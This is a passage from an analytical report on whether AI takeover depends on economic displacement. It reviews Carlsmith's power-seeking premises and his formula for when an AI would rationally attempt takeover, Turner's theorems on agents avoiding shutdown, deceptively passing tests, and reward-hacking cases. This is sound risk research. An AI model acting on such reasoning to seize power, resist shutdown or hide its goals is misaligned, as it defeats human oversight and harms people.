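The other way to repair the argument doesn't require AI to control anyone. Some ways of gaining power-to leave other people worse off, though others don't. A company that invents a better mining technique can increase the supply of metal for everybody. But a thief gains only what the victim loses, and taking the last easily reached ore leaves none for others, even if the miner had a right to it. Using power can also harm people, since a system that reshapes the physical world for its own purposes may make it less habitable for them.

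This repair doesn't need a Goldilocks zone. A system that wants all the farmland has a reason to take it from people whose labour is worthless to it and whose anger it can ignore. But the scope of its goals matters even more here. Systems with modest goals need little and would probably leave plenty for everyone else. Only a system that could always use more would have a reason to leave people with too little to live on.

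It also matters how often one party's gain in power-to reduces another's, a question Tarsney takes up. He describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they will go along with whatever any one of them suggests. Each has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. But if they want different toppings and nobody will give way, one person can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't stop it. Tarsney concludes that in such conditions power is at least partly rivalrous.

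The best qualification of Bales's diagnosis is that if AI systems and humans want incompatible things and neither will defer, AI's gain leads to humans' loss much more directly than the cancer example suggests. The repaired argument still depends on showing that the goals conflict, and humans lose only to the extent that they do. For example, a system that cares only about one stock trade has little conflict with most people.

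One party can also lose when nobody wants a conflict. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built simulated grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that could move the boxes in their way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's "empowerment", a measure of power-to based on how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. It is the mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*) between the agent's next few actions *A* and the state *S* of the world after them. If the world ends up in the same state whatever the bystander does, the bystander's empowerment is zero.

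The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander was worse off in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. The bystander's empowerment played no part in the assistant's training, so the losses were a side effect of helping the user.

Yang and colleagues designed these worlds to elicit the problem, and the bystanders follow fixed rules instead of adapting as people would, so the percentages can't be applied to a real office or city. The rate also varied a great deal with the assistant's objective, even when the layouts were held fixed. The experiment shows that one party's gain in power-to can leave another worse off without any attempt at control. But the party that gained was the simulated human user, not the AI, so the result is closer to displacement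 that benefits some people and harms others than to takeover.

### The ten claims

Bales ends with ten claims used in the case for human disempowerment. Four concern the goals of AI systems, three concern their ability to gain power, and three concern the circumstances. He presents them as parts of a case about takeover. The right-hand column below, added for this report, shows which outcome each claim is needed for.

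| Claim | Which outcome needs it |
|---|---|
| Some AI systems will be goal-driven. | Takeover |
| Some of these will have broadly-scoped goals. | Takeover, at least in its radical forms |
| Humans will lack the control needed to make these goals compatible with human flourishing. | Takeover |
| The goals will give systems a reason to seek power. | Takeover |
| Some goal-driven systems will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks. | Both, though displacement needs only the capability, and "as good but cheaper" would do |
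| Goal-driven systems will outnumber humans. | Neither strictly; displacement needs enough AI to do most of the work, and a few very capable systems might manage a takeover |
| Humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems. | Displacement; it makes takeover easier |
| A Goldilocks zone exists. | Takeover, if it works through power over people |
| Force will get AI more from human labour, and protect it better from human threats, than cooperation would. | Takeover, if it works through power over people |
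| AI will seek power-to in contexts where gaining it disempowers others. | Both, though displacement needs only the loss and not the seeking |

The claim about voluntary handover describes the central event in displacement, but it appears in a list about takeover. Bales includes it because systems that already run parts of the economy and the armed forces would be well placed to gain more power if they tried. The handover therefore bears only on whether a takeover attempt would succeed. Even if people handed over every factory and ministry, the claims about the systems' goals would be no better supported.

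The list isn't a complete argument for displacement either. It leaves out the premises that no collective action will stop the handover and that people's influence depended on the need for their work. Establishing all ten claims would not show that a population without jobs would lose its votes.

Bales doesn't think that all ten must be true for humans to suffer radical disempowerment, or that disempowerment would be certain if they were. He notes that Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are among those most worried about takeover, expect AI that is far more capable than humans, has broadly-scoped goals and pursues power without limit. If they are right, he thinks the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong. But he finds the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative and the matter unsettled, though he personally takes the lack of strong evidence as a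 reason for scepticism.

### Power given and power taken

Bales is concerned with AI actively seizing power, so he sets aside the possibility that wide deployment of AI will make the world too complex for people to understand or shape. For most of the paper he also assumes that AI systems will seek power and get it. This lets him examine whether AI gaining power implies that humans lose it, but it leaves unexamined the step from people giving AI power to AI taking it.

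His distinction can't expose a mistake there, because both may be power-to, but a different analysis of power can. *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) defines social power as the capacity to bring about outcomes with some people's assistance and despite others' resistance, where either group may be empty. Abizadeh argues that theorists since Max Weber have wrongly assumed that all social power includes the capacity to overcome resistance. The basketball coach has plenty of power as long as the team cooperates, but might have none if the players walked out.

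An AI that runs a power grid could be in the coach's position. It keeps the lights on with help from the owners who gave it the controls, the engineers who maintain its computers and the customers who pay. That doesn't show it could keep control of the grid if all of them turned against it. Someone might argue that people will give AI enormous power, that enormously powerful parties can overcome resistance, and that AI will therefore be able to overcome ours. Both premises are about the capacity to achieve things, but the meaning of "power" changes from a capacity that may depend on other people's help to one that works even when they resist.

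The missing premise is that AI would keep its power after people withdrew their help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats delegation as an existential concern only once people have permanently lost the ability to change the objectives and the rules. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping that ability. But they could lose it without anyone seizing power, as in the Hammer Co. world, where nobody would dare to switch off the robots.

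Repairing the argument by appealing to scarce resources has a similar limit. A system that bought all the farmland at market prices could leave people as hungry as one that stole it. Bales's reasoning about scarce resources applies to both the purchase and the theft, so it supports a conclusion about disempowerment more directly than one about seizure.

His diagnosis also can't be used to dismiss displacement, because humans might lose control without AI gaining it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, AI can make people lose control through disruption alone. Exposing the equivocation defeats arguments that start from AI's gain, but not arguments that start from disruption. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Kulveit co-wrote, describes a legal system in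 which AI drafts and interprets laws until citizens can't follow them without AI's help. Those citizens have lost much of their influence over the law, whether or not any AI wanted it.

Bales comes closest to this possibility in his footnotes, where he considers that many systems with modest goals could each take a little and together leave people without the resources they need. He sets the case aside because modelling how so many systems interact would take a separate paper. The result would be hard to call a seizure of power, since none of the systems would have tried to take control of anything.

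## The view that takeover has an argument of its own

The best-known arguments for takeover risk are about AI systems that try to take control. They don't require AI to have displaced anyone first, although they use economics to explain why people would build such systems.

### Six premises

The version that Thorstad criticises comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion), and know enough about the world to see how power over people would help their plans. Call these systems strategic planners. Carlsmith argues that by 2070:

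1. It will become possible and affordable to build strategic planners (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some of those that people deploy will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (65%).
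5. This power-seeking will scale until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each percentage is Carlsmith's estimate of how likely the premise is if all the earlier ones are true. Together they give a chance of about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

Even if it were certain that companies could build strategic planners and had strong reasons to, which are the first two premises, the 2021 figures for the other four would give only about a 10% chance of catastrophe. Most of the doubt is about what the systems would do and whether people could stop them.

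### Where economics comes in

Only the second premise is about incentives, and it doesn't predict displacement. Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate valuable work, and asks whether they will need systems that plan strategically to do it. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require a system that understands the uses of power, and factories often do well with specialised machines. He gives a 20% chance that the premise is false, mainly because collections of narrower systems might do the work instead. If they did, Hammer Co. could dismiss its whole staff and this argument for takeover would still fail at its second premise.

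Carlsmith does return to competition when he defends the later premises. He imagines scientists engineering chimpanzees cleverer than humans and keeping them in a laboratory, where the chimps work for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, plan election campaigns and win wars. They don't care about helping people, and would seize power if it got them more food. Carlsmith thinks people would find it harder and harder not to use the chimps, because anyone who refused would lose elections, markets and battles to those who didn't. The chimps might cooperate at first, but as more people relied on them, they would get better opportunities to seize power.

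Competition also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a safe system costs more or does less than a risky one, careful developers fall behind careless ones. Carlsmith compares this with climate change, where scientists reached a consensus decades ago but emissions kept rising.

So economics appears in more than one premise, but in each it explains why people would deploy a dangerous system or fail to withdraw it, not why the chimps would want power.

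### Why a system would turn against people

A misaligned AI doesn't necessarily have a motive to take over. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its goals, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People could be badly hurt, but the system does nothing to stop engineers from fixing it. He is more worried about a system that would break into other computers to pursue its goal, or prevent the engineers from changing it. He expects many misaligned AIs that plan strategically to behave this way, because power helps with almost any goal.

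One objection is that most people understand the uses of power but don't spend their lives pursuing it. Carlsmith answers that few people try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power someone seeks depends on their abilities and circumstances as well as their goals, and a very capable AI might find power easy to gain.

Developers would prefer to build systems without such goals, but current methods select systems by how they behave and don't set their goals directly. An AI trained on mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit may learn to look for green arrows, and nobody would find out until it met a maze with the arrow somewhere else. An AI that plans strategically could be harder to catch, because if it wanted to be deployed, it would have a reason to pass its tests.

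Even then, a system that seeks power may not get enough of it to take over. Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of disempowering humanity. To do that, AI systems would have to escape detection or survive it, and gain computing power, money and some control over the physical world. Displacement would help them because more factories and weapons would be automated, but they could also get people to work for them.

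Carlsmith adds that a misaligned system might gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. His conclusion is somewhat broader than takeover, since it could include a system that became dominant through trade while pursuing a goal its designers never intended. This case still differs from the Hammer Co. story, which does not depend on a system having unintended goals.

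### When takeover would be a rational choice

The 2021 argument includes little about how a system would weigh attempting takeover against its other options. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) tries to fill this gap by listing what must be true for an AI to rationally choose takeover.

Some of the conditions concern the AI's ability to plan. It must be able to compare plans and choose one, its behaviour must come from that planning, and it must stick to the plan long enough to finish. It must also consider takeover as an option, which a person sent to fetch coffee normally doesn't. Other conditions concern the AI's goals. It must care about what happens in the world, over a period long enough for it to take power and then use it, so an AI that has five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

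Carlsmith thinks developers will build systems that meet most of these conditions, because a good assistant or manager would meet them too. He is less sure how far ahead the systems' goals will extend. Helping a company grow over the next five years requires some patience, but it doesn't require the concern for the rest of history that the classic arguments often assume.

A system that met all these conditions would still attempt takeover only if that were its best option. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who considers hacking into her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how likely she is to succeed, and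 how bad it would be to get caught.

The 2024 framework applies the same five factors to AI. If the system weighs them roughly as expected values, it will attempt takeover when

*p*(*V* − *C*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success, *V* is the value it puts on the world after a successful takeover, and *C* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over. *F* is the value it puts on a failed attempt, and *B* is the value of its best alternative. The formula is a simplification, and Carlsmith warns that an AI's attitudes to the end and the means may not combine so simply.

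It does show how much the classic argument, which he finds in the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, relies on takeover being easy. If an AI is almost certain to succeed, *p* is close to 1 and the consequences of failure hardly affect its choice. If it can also choose from many routes, it can probably find one it doesn't mind taking, so *C* is close to zero. That leaves *V* > *B*, so the AI needs only a slight preference for a world it controls.

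Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip shows how slight the preference for takeover could be. After making one, the AI takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Suppose it is already 99.9% sure, that takeover would make it certain, and that a failed attempt would get the paperclip destroyed. If it cares about nothing else, it should attempt takeover only if its chance of success is above 99.9%. Carlsmith similarly argues that even a 1% risk of failure would make the plan look less appealing.

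If takeover is difficult, the other factors matter too. A system trained not to lie might be unable to take over without lying. It might also have to destroy the things it wanted to control. The alternative to takeover might be attractive, especially if the system could get rich lawfully, as Matthew Barnett argued in a comment on the framework. Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument depends very heavily on the claim that some AI will be able to take over "very easily", by a wide variety of methods.

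In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could gain so large an advantage, especially if progress is fast. But he thinks people should try to prevent this and may well succeed. Without that advantage, he thinks it is much less clear that even a superintelligent AI's incentives would favour takeover.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assume an AI with that kind of advantage in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can't choose a modern AI's goals because they grow it through training rather than designing it piece by piece. A superintelligence built this way, they say, would have strange goals and use the Earth's resources for them, and people would die because they couldn't stop it.

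No step in this core argument depends on economic displacement. A laboratory could build the superintelligence while nearly everyone still had a job. Profit may explain why a company would build it, as in Carlsmith's second premise, but the deaths follow from the superintelligence's goals and strength.

Yudkowsky does discuss displacement in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He is answering people who hope that trade will protect humanity because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party's work is worth the cost of keeping it alive. Horses could still pull carts after people had engines, but their work didn't always pay for their hay, and some went to the glue factory.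 A superintelligence might likewise get more from the sunlight that falls on Earth than humans could offer in exchange.

In this argument, displacement removes a reason to spare people but doesn't give an AI the power to harm them. The example of the horses doesn't show how an AI would get that power, because the horses already belonged to someone who could sell them for glue. People have property, votes and armies to protect them. The essay responds to one reason for feeling safe, and anyone using it as an argument for takeover has to show separately that an AI could overcome those protections.

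### From useful to pursued

Thorstad objects that arguments like Carlsmith's don't show that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. He separates three claims that people often conflate under the name "instrumental convergence". The weakest is that power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

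Almost everyone accepts the weakest claim. The employee could use $10 million, but she also has a conscience and a life she may not want to leave. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks the poor odds are only part of the reason, because most people wouldn't enjoy ruling it.

A common reply is that AI systems will be misaligned and so won't share these scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument works only if systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or want something else so much that it outweighs any harm to people. The known examples of faulty goals are much milder. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Another, whose reward depended on having no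 visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head.

Thorstad also argues that more capable systems understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, how it would cure cancer as fast as possible if it were superintelligent. He then raised an example of Russell's, asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no, with sensible moral reasons.

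GPT-4o's answer shows that it knew the right thing to say, which is weak evidence about its goals. Carlsmith had already argued in 2021 that a capable system would understand what people want, and that the difficulty is getting it to want the same thing. If trainers reward clever agents with bananas, the agents may learn what counts as good behaviour, and behave well, while caring only about bananas. Tests of what models do when they have something to gain are more relevant. But Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with people who predict catastrophe, and examples of agents that hoard keys don't come close to meeting it.

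### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, which has inspired several later theorems. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The agent's power in a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

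*V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect if it starts in *s* and always makes the best choice. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power should reflect only what the agent can do next. E is an average over the different rewards the states might have. *γ*, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when *γ* is close to 1.

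The theorems show, roughly, that states with more options give the agent more power under most ways of assigning the rewards, and that moving towards such states tends to be the best choice. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in any one of three other states. If the four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, shutting down is the best choice in only a quarter of the possible orders, so the agent would avoid it in most of them.

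Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad gives three reasons why their theorems don't establish this.

The result about shutdown may explain why an AI that already aims to disempower humanity would be hard to switch off, but it doesn't show that an AI would have that aim. "Power" in the theorems is a kind of power-to, and an agent could seek it to save whales. Citing the theorems as proof that AI will seek power *over people* would be the mistake that Bales describes.

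Thorstad's next reason is that the result depends on how the model represents shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would go there. A sensible agent would presumably see little difference between shutting down and counting sheep forever. If so, the number of states is weak evidence of what it would choose.

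The most serious problem is that the theorems count possible goals without accounting for how likely training is to produce each one. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most ways of shuffling his values among options like robbery, blackmail and murder would make him a criminal, but he isn't dangerous on that account, because his upbringing didn't shuffle his values at random. Carlsmith makes a similar point with an example he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to doubt a car that engineers have built. Carlsmith says it is an open empirical question whether AI developers have that much control over their systems' goals.

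### A premise in dispute

Carlsmith had answered an earlier version of the objection in 2024. A commenter on his framework quoted Thorstad's 2023 criticism and said the 2021 report had ignored the costs and benefits an AI would weigh before attempting takeover. Carlsmith replied that this wasn't quite right and pointed to the parts of the report on controlling an AI's circumstances and capabilities. One passage describes hiring a contractor called Bob, who cares about his own money and not his employer's. The employer pays Bob, keeps him away from the company bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. This arrangement works even though their goals differ, but would work less well if Bob were a brilliant hacker.

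He also conceded that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of the report. It argued that a misaligned system would seek power in *some* possible situations, but the conclusion requires it to do so in situations it will actually meet. He wrote that there isn't a "very clean argument" for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AI that can't take over easily. There is mostly a list of challenges, which become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

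After this concession, Carlsmith and Thorstad are closer than they first appear. Both think that what an AI will do depends on its other goals and its circumstances, not just on how useful power is. They differ over how worried to be in the meantime. Thorstad thinks that the scale of governments' response to the risk requires a much stronger argument, while Carlsmith thinks the challenges are enough to make the risk serious.

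Neither this dispute nor the six premises involves confusing displacement with takeover. Carlsmith uses economic incentives to explain why people would build and deploy strategic planners, and has separate premises for the systems' motives and their success. The disputed premise is that some systems' incentives would favour seizing power in the situations they actually face. Yudkowsky and Soares also need this premise, though it is easier to defend for an AI as strong as the one they describe.

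The argument could still equivocate on another word, "planning." Carlsmith warns that people may use a weak sense of it at one point and a stronger sense at another. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but represents nothing beyond the board. Companies clearly want AI that can plan a week of programming. Someone who treats that demand as proof that companies want a system that will consider every route to its goals, including routes through power over people, has changed the meaning of "planning" between the second premise and the fourth.

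## The view that displacement alone would be a catastrophe

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and five co-authors argue that displacement could end just as badly as a takeover. People could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and might eventually die out.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and his co-authors start from the claim that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work and the thinking. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. They argue that if AI takes over the work and the thinking, deliberate steering will weaken too, and the systems will drift away from what people want. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI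 may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

Firms have had to pay people to work, and workers have spent their wages on things they wanted. A fully automated firm pays no wages, and its best customers may be other automated firms. People also lose the jobs in which they made economic decisions, such as what to produce and where to invest.

Ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that stopped its followers from working or feeding themselves tended to disappear along with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that because AI can write stories, make arguments and keep people company, ideas could flourish even if they were bad for everyone who held them. Tom Davidson rejects much of the paper's case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* but calls this a great point.

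Kulveit told CBS News that states have needed taxpayers and soldiers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, supports the thesis in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* but doubts that taxes matter so much. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or not turn up for work. Even dictators have had to keep their subjects alive and productive, and to worry about pushing them too far, but a ruler with automated factories and police would have less to worry about.

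### Failures that feed one another

If one of these systems fails, people might use another to repair it, for instance by voting to tax AI companies and share out the money. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the companies would spend part of their growing wealth on influencing voters and officials, and that the resulting policies would make them richer still. AI could also give governments more influence over what people believe, which would make it harder for people to organise.

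Davidson asks why the feedback loops wouldn't protect people instead, since the three systems start out serving people reasonably well and might keep one another doing so. Rich humans could pay for culture they like, and that culture could support governments that protect their wealth. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, similarly complains that the paper includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describes a society moving towards catastrophe with no serious opposition.

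A feedback loop can run in either direction, so the paper's argument requires some pressure that keeps pushing the same way. It relies on competition, which rewards whoever hands more to AI. Jedlička expects people to push back. If they did so effectively, links between the economy, culture and the state could spread the recovery just as they might have spread the damage.

The paper also distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep a good deal of wealth and may even get richer, but their share of influence shrinks because the AI-run part of the economy grows faster. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need to live. Retired people in a booming city may experience something like both. Their savings grow every year, but more slowly than their neighbours' incomes, and they are in real trouble only if the neighbours bid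 up the rent beyond what they can pay. Evidence of relative disempowerment doesn't show that absolute disempowerment will follow.

### Losing the power to bid

David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, had described a similar danger five years earlier. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) surveys research that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. One hazard it lists is economic displacement, in which most people have "no power to bid for the continued preservation of the human species".

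In Critch and Krueger's scenario, idealists set up companies that AI runs without human staff, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more transparent. Other such companies go into mining, oil drilling and forestry. Eventually the companies can sustain and expand an economy among themselves, without human workers or customers. Critch and Krueger say that an economy in which machines did most of the trading would be bleak for many people but would not yet threaten their survival. The threat comes when the machine economy no longer needs humans at all, because humans then have nothing to trade for the resources they need to live.

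Critch and Krueger call AI technology *prepotent* if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them agreed to try. They suggest that the machine economy could become prepotent once people had lost their leverage as trading partners, and that "misalignment is relatively likely to follow".

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" calls a prepotent AI system "misaligned" if humans can't survive its effects, whatever the system's goals. Anyone who quoted the paper's sentence about misaligned systems as a forecast that companies would turn against people would be giving "misaligned" a different meaning.

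People who hold this view expect humans to die as a side effect. People need particular temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. An economy that doesn't depend on people could use up something they need or poison it with waste. To prevent this, the leading companies would have to coordinate to provide, or at least allow, something like welfare payments and environmental protection, even though people's work would no longer be worth anything to them.

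The argument's weakest step is from lost trade leverage to prepotence. People with nothing to sell can still pass laws and cut power cables. For the machine economy to be prepotent, something must stop people from closing the mines even if they all want to. People in the Hammer Co. world are deterred from switching off the robots because they depend on them, but they could still choose to do it and accept the harm, so dependence isn't enough. If the companies defend themselves, the argument relies on the premise that AI can overcome human resistance, which comes from the case for takeover.

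They also briefly mention that humanity might be able to prevent its extinction at every point and still fail to do so. This possibility fits displacement better because it doesn't require people to be powerless, but it needs an explanation of why people would do nothing to save themselves.

### From irrelevance to death

*Gradual Disempowerment* ends with the claim that for people who can't command resources or influence outcomes, "even basic self-preservation and sustenance may become unfeasible". Keeping humanity alive and flourishing takes a large amount of the world's resources, and automated firms could outbid people for farmland worldwide, much as retired tenants can be priced out by rising rents. The loss of influence would be global and permanent, so no unaffected country could come to the rescue.

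Hungry people would probably not respect the sale, though. If they tried to take back the fields, somebody would have to stop them. An automated police force could do this by enforcing the law, as police officers already do when they evict tenants. The system would be following orders and using powers that people had given the police, so this wouldn't be a takeover in the usual sense. But it would need the ability to overcome human resistance, which is the first premise of the takeover argument. The story therefore depends on AI having that ability, but not on AI having a motive to take over.

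A few powerful humans might also give the orders that harm everyone else. One commenter on Davidson's post imagined rich owners who could easily afford to keep humanity alive but preferred to spend the resources on something else, such as a simulation of humanity's greatest achievements. Davidson answered that keeping everyone alive would be very cheap, as long as people limited how many children they had.

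Loss of control could become permanent well before anyone died. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point when people die from the point when they no longer have any way out. He quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who thought people might lose any way out in one to five years, through economic competition or psychological dependence, while extinction was 10 to 20 years away. These are guesses, and they leave open whether living under AI would be a catastrophe for people who were still alive. Davidson thinks handing decisions to AI that shared people's values could be very good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. The economics of displacement doesn't settle this question, so anyone who regards any permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe has to answer his argument.

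### A test case

Mowshowitz states a particularly strong form of the thesis. Even if engineers succeed in aligning AI with its users and developers, he expects people to voluntarily grant it more and more power until it controls the future, and he concludes that "it is unlikely that humans survive it for long". He says explicitly that this doesn't require the AI systems to be misaligned, disobey instructions, revolt or collude.

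He adds the premise, which he says the paper doesn't state, that AI systems will increasingly operate without any owner in control of them, because a system that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't. On this view, a person who wants something done will do best to give a superintelligent AI that goal and set it free to gather resources.

The argument needs the premise that the systems no longer obey their users, because otherwise the users could tell them to stop when food ran short. Once the systems are free, they often have what Mowshowitz calls "maximalist" goals, such as making as much money as possible. They also have more leverage than people and are better at persuasion, while people gradually lose the ability to rebel. In these respects they resemble the dangerous systems in Carlsmith's argument, although people gave Mowshowitz's systems their position. Nobody misunderstood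 an instruction, but maximalist goals are the kind that, on Bales's account, give AI a reason to leave people with too little to live on.

Mowshowitz states the extra premise and gives a reason for it, so he doesn't equivocate. But his conclusion depends on AI that has very broad goals and that nobody can switch off, which is much more than Hammer Co. needed to dismiss its staff. His argument doesn't involve a hostile takeover, but it shares some premises with arguments that predict one. A reader who accepts only that AI will do all the work doesn't yet have a reason to expect death.

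### Who owns the capital

Davidson's simpler objection to the economic part of the case is that people who lose their wages can still receive income from capital, such as factories, computers and shares. Humans own these assets now, and very capable AI could help them invest. If AI earns nothing for itself, all income still goes to humans, although only some people would get much of it.

A small example shows what this objection gets right. Suppose 100 people produce $10 million worth of goods a year. Labour receives $6 million of this, or $60,000 each. The other $4 million goes to ten of them, who own all the capital. AI then does all the work, output doubles to $20 million and wages fall to zero. The ten owners now receive $2 million each and the other 90 people get nothing. Labour's share has fallen from 60% to zero, but humans still receive all the income. A 30% tax on capital income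 would raise $6 million, enough to pay all 100 people their old wage.

The result changes if AI owns some of the capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, have a model that allows for this. They expect that once AI can do every essential task, the share of income that goes to computing hardware and robots will rise towards 100%. They also point out that an autonomous AI owner affects a country's population in the same way as a foreign one, because the income goes elsewhere in both cases. If there are no taxes or foreign owners, and AI owns the same fraction of every kind of capital, their formula simplifies to

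*h* = *w* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

where *h* is the human share of income, *w* is labour's share and *a* is the fraction of capital that AI owns. If AI owned half the capital while labour still received 60% of income, humans would get 80%. With labour's share at zero, they would get 50%. Wages protect people against losing ownership. Displacement removes that protection, but on its own it doesn't reduce humanity's share.

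People's share of capital falls steadily only if AI's holdings grow faster than theirs. If AI starts with 1% of the capital, everyone earns a 10% annual return, and AI reinvests all of its income while people spend half of theirs, AI's capital grows by 10% a year and people's by 5%.

| Year | Capital that AI owns | Human-owned capital, compared with year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 9% | 11 times as much |
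| 100 | 51% | 132 times as much |
| 150 | 92% | about 1,500 times as much |

By year 150, people own less than a tenth of the capital but are vastly richer than when they started, so their disempowerment is relative rather than absolute. They would go hungry only if they owned too little of some necessity, such as land, and its price rose faster than their wealth. A 50% tax on AI's income would stop the shift in ownership, because AI's capital would then grow no faster than people's. Davidson thinks people could easily set the rate above 50%.

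### The missing premise about ownership

Davidson says the paper gives little explanation of why AI would own capital. Competition doesn't seem to require it, since an owner could let an AI run a business unsupervised and still keep the profits. The economic argument is therefore missing the premise that AI will end up owning capital, and the case for total disempowerment needs that premise or a substitute.

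*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which robots displace humans without seizing anything. In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They become the main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of voters. The story depends on somebody having granted the robots property and voting rights.

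Even AI that earned wages might not accumulate much wealth. Davidson argues that because people can make more AI workers quickly, competition would push AI wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving the AI nothing to save. A commenter objected that by the same reasoning companies could never grow, although some earn more than their costs and reinvest the difference. Davidson replied that AI wages would probably stay close to that cost, which would slow AI's accumulation of wealth without ruling it out.

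A comment in the same discussion, apparently by Kulveit, suggests that even without AI ownership, people may have little say over assets they own on paper. His example is HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, which collects money in the king's name. Medieval kings had a good deal of control over customs revenue and could spend it, but the present king can't. In the formula, *a* would then have to include capital that humans own but no longer control, so it could approach 100% without any change in ownership.

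The comment also questions how safe the ownership would be. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and people without wages would depend on it more. Another commenter argued that someone who loses their savings can survive by working, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. It is also difficult to invest sensibly in an economy that is changing radically. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, compares human owners of capital to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but still missed out on most of the new wealth.

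The aristocrats' example illustrates a loss of relative position, since many of them stayed comfortable. It also differs from Davidson's case because the new wealth went to other people, who had property rights of their own. For the parallel to hold, AI would need something equivalent to those rights.

Even if Davidson is right about humanity as a whole, most people could lose badly. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates of the Gini coefficient for the United States, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. An economy that paid only the owners of capital would therefore be far more unequal than today's unless governments intervened. The researchers favour giving everyone a stake in the capital, or a basic income funded by taxes on it.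 Their analysis assumes that AI is aligned with people.

### Alignment with an institution

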